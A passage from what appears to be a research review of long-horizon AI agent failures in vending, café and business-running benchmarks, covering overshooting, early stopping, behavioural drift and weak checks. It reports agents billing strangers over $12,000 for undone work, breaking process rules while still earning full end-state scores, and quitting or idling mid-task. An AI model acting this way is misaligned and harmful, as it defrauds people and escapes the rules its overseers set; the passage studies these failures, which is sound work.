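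Overshooting occurs in real businesses too. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes in a talk also called *Vending-Bench* how the company put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent ordered too much and lost about $6,000. It also believed a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount.

### Stopping before the work is done

The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes an agent that gave up. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed its orders had arrived. It couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business. It later sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

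Newer agents with open-ended goals sometimes do very little. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven frontier models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Others did harm, such as Qwen 3.8, which billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

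Inactivity isn't always a mistake. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all of them, so this score can't be used to tell whether an inactive agent gave up or was sensibly restrained.

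A countable target makes early stopping easier to identify. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents keep working until an outside check confirms they have completed a stated number of items, and found that high counts remain difficult even for stronger agents. Early stopping was not the main problem in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), where the 17 frontier agents worked for 88.9 minutes on average under a 90-minute limit, so very few runs can have ended early. The benchmark's analysis attributes unsuccessful runs to failures to sustain progress, verify completion and finish within the budget.

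### Long contexts, training and weak checks

A long context alone explains little of the drift in the fund simulation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. Experiments by Menon and colleagues also support the explanation, because models that resisted 30 quarters of pressure on their own often drifted when they took over after 30 quarters of someone else's bad decisions.

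The failures in *BioBlue* came long before the context window was full, and *Vending-Bench* found no clear link between a full window and an agent's breakdown. However, length does seem to affect whether agents obey prohibitions. There is stronger evidence that summaries cause failures, because restoring the rule missing from the summary prevented the violation in an otherwise identical task.

Training affects when agents stop. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on example runs of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K agent tended to give up too soon. The 16K agent recovered well from errors but often kept correcting a working solution until it broke. On one task that didn't need long runs, the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and the 8K agent in 5 of 8, a small sample. All these tasks end,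 so the comparison can't show whether training on them makes agents worse at continuing tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training teaches models to maximise by default, but they didn't vary the training to test this.

Scoring only the end result plausibly leads agents to break rules. *OPRD* (2026) points out that a check on the final state of the code gives an agent little guidance about rules it should follow along the way. An agent that breaks a rule halfway through but still delivers working code gets a full score. This is like rewarding an agent for having the pole up at the end when the goal is to keep it up the whole time.

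The evidence that weak checks cause early stopping comes mostly from descriptions of failed runs. For example, some agents in the training study checked only rough features of their work and stopped while it still had errors. A separate evaluator, such as the one behind `/goal`, can send such an agent back to work if the errors show up in the conversation. It is less effective at enforcing a rule like "wait for approval", because it runs after each turn, when the agent may already have acted.
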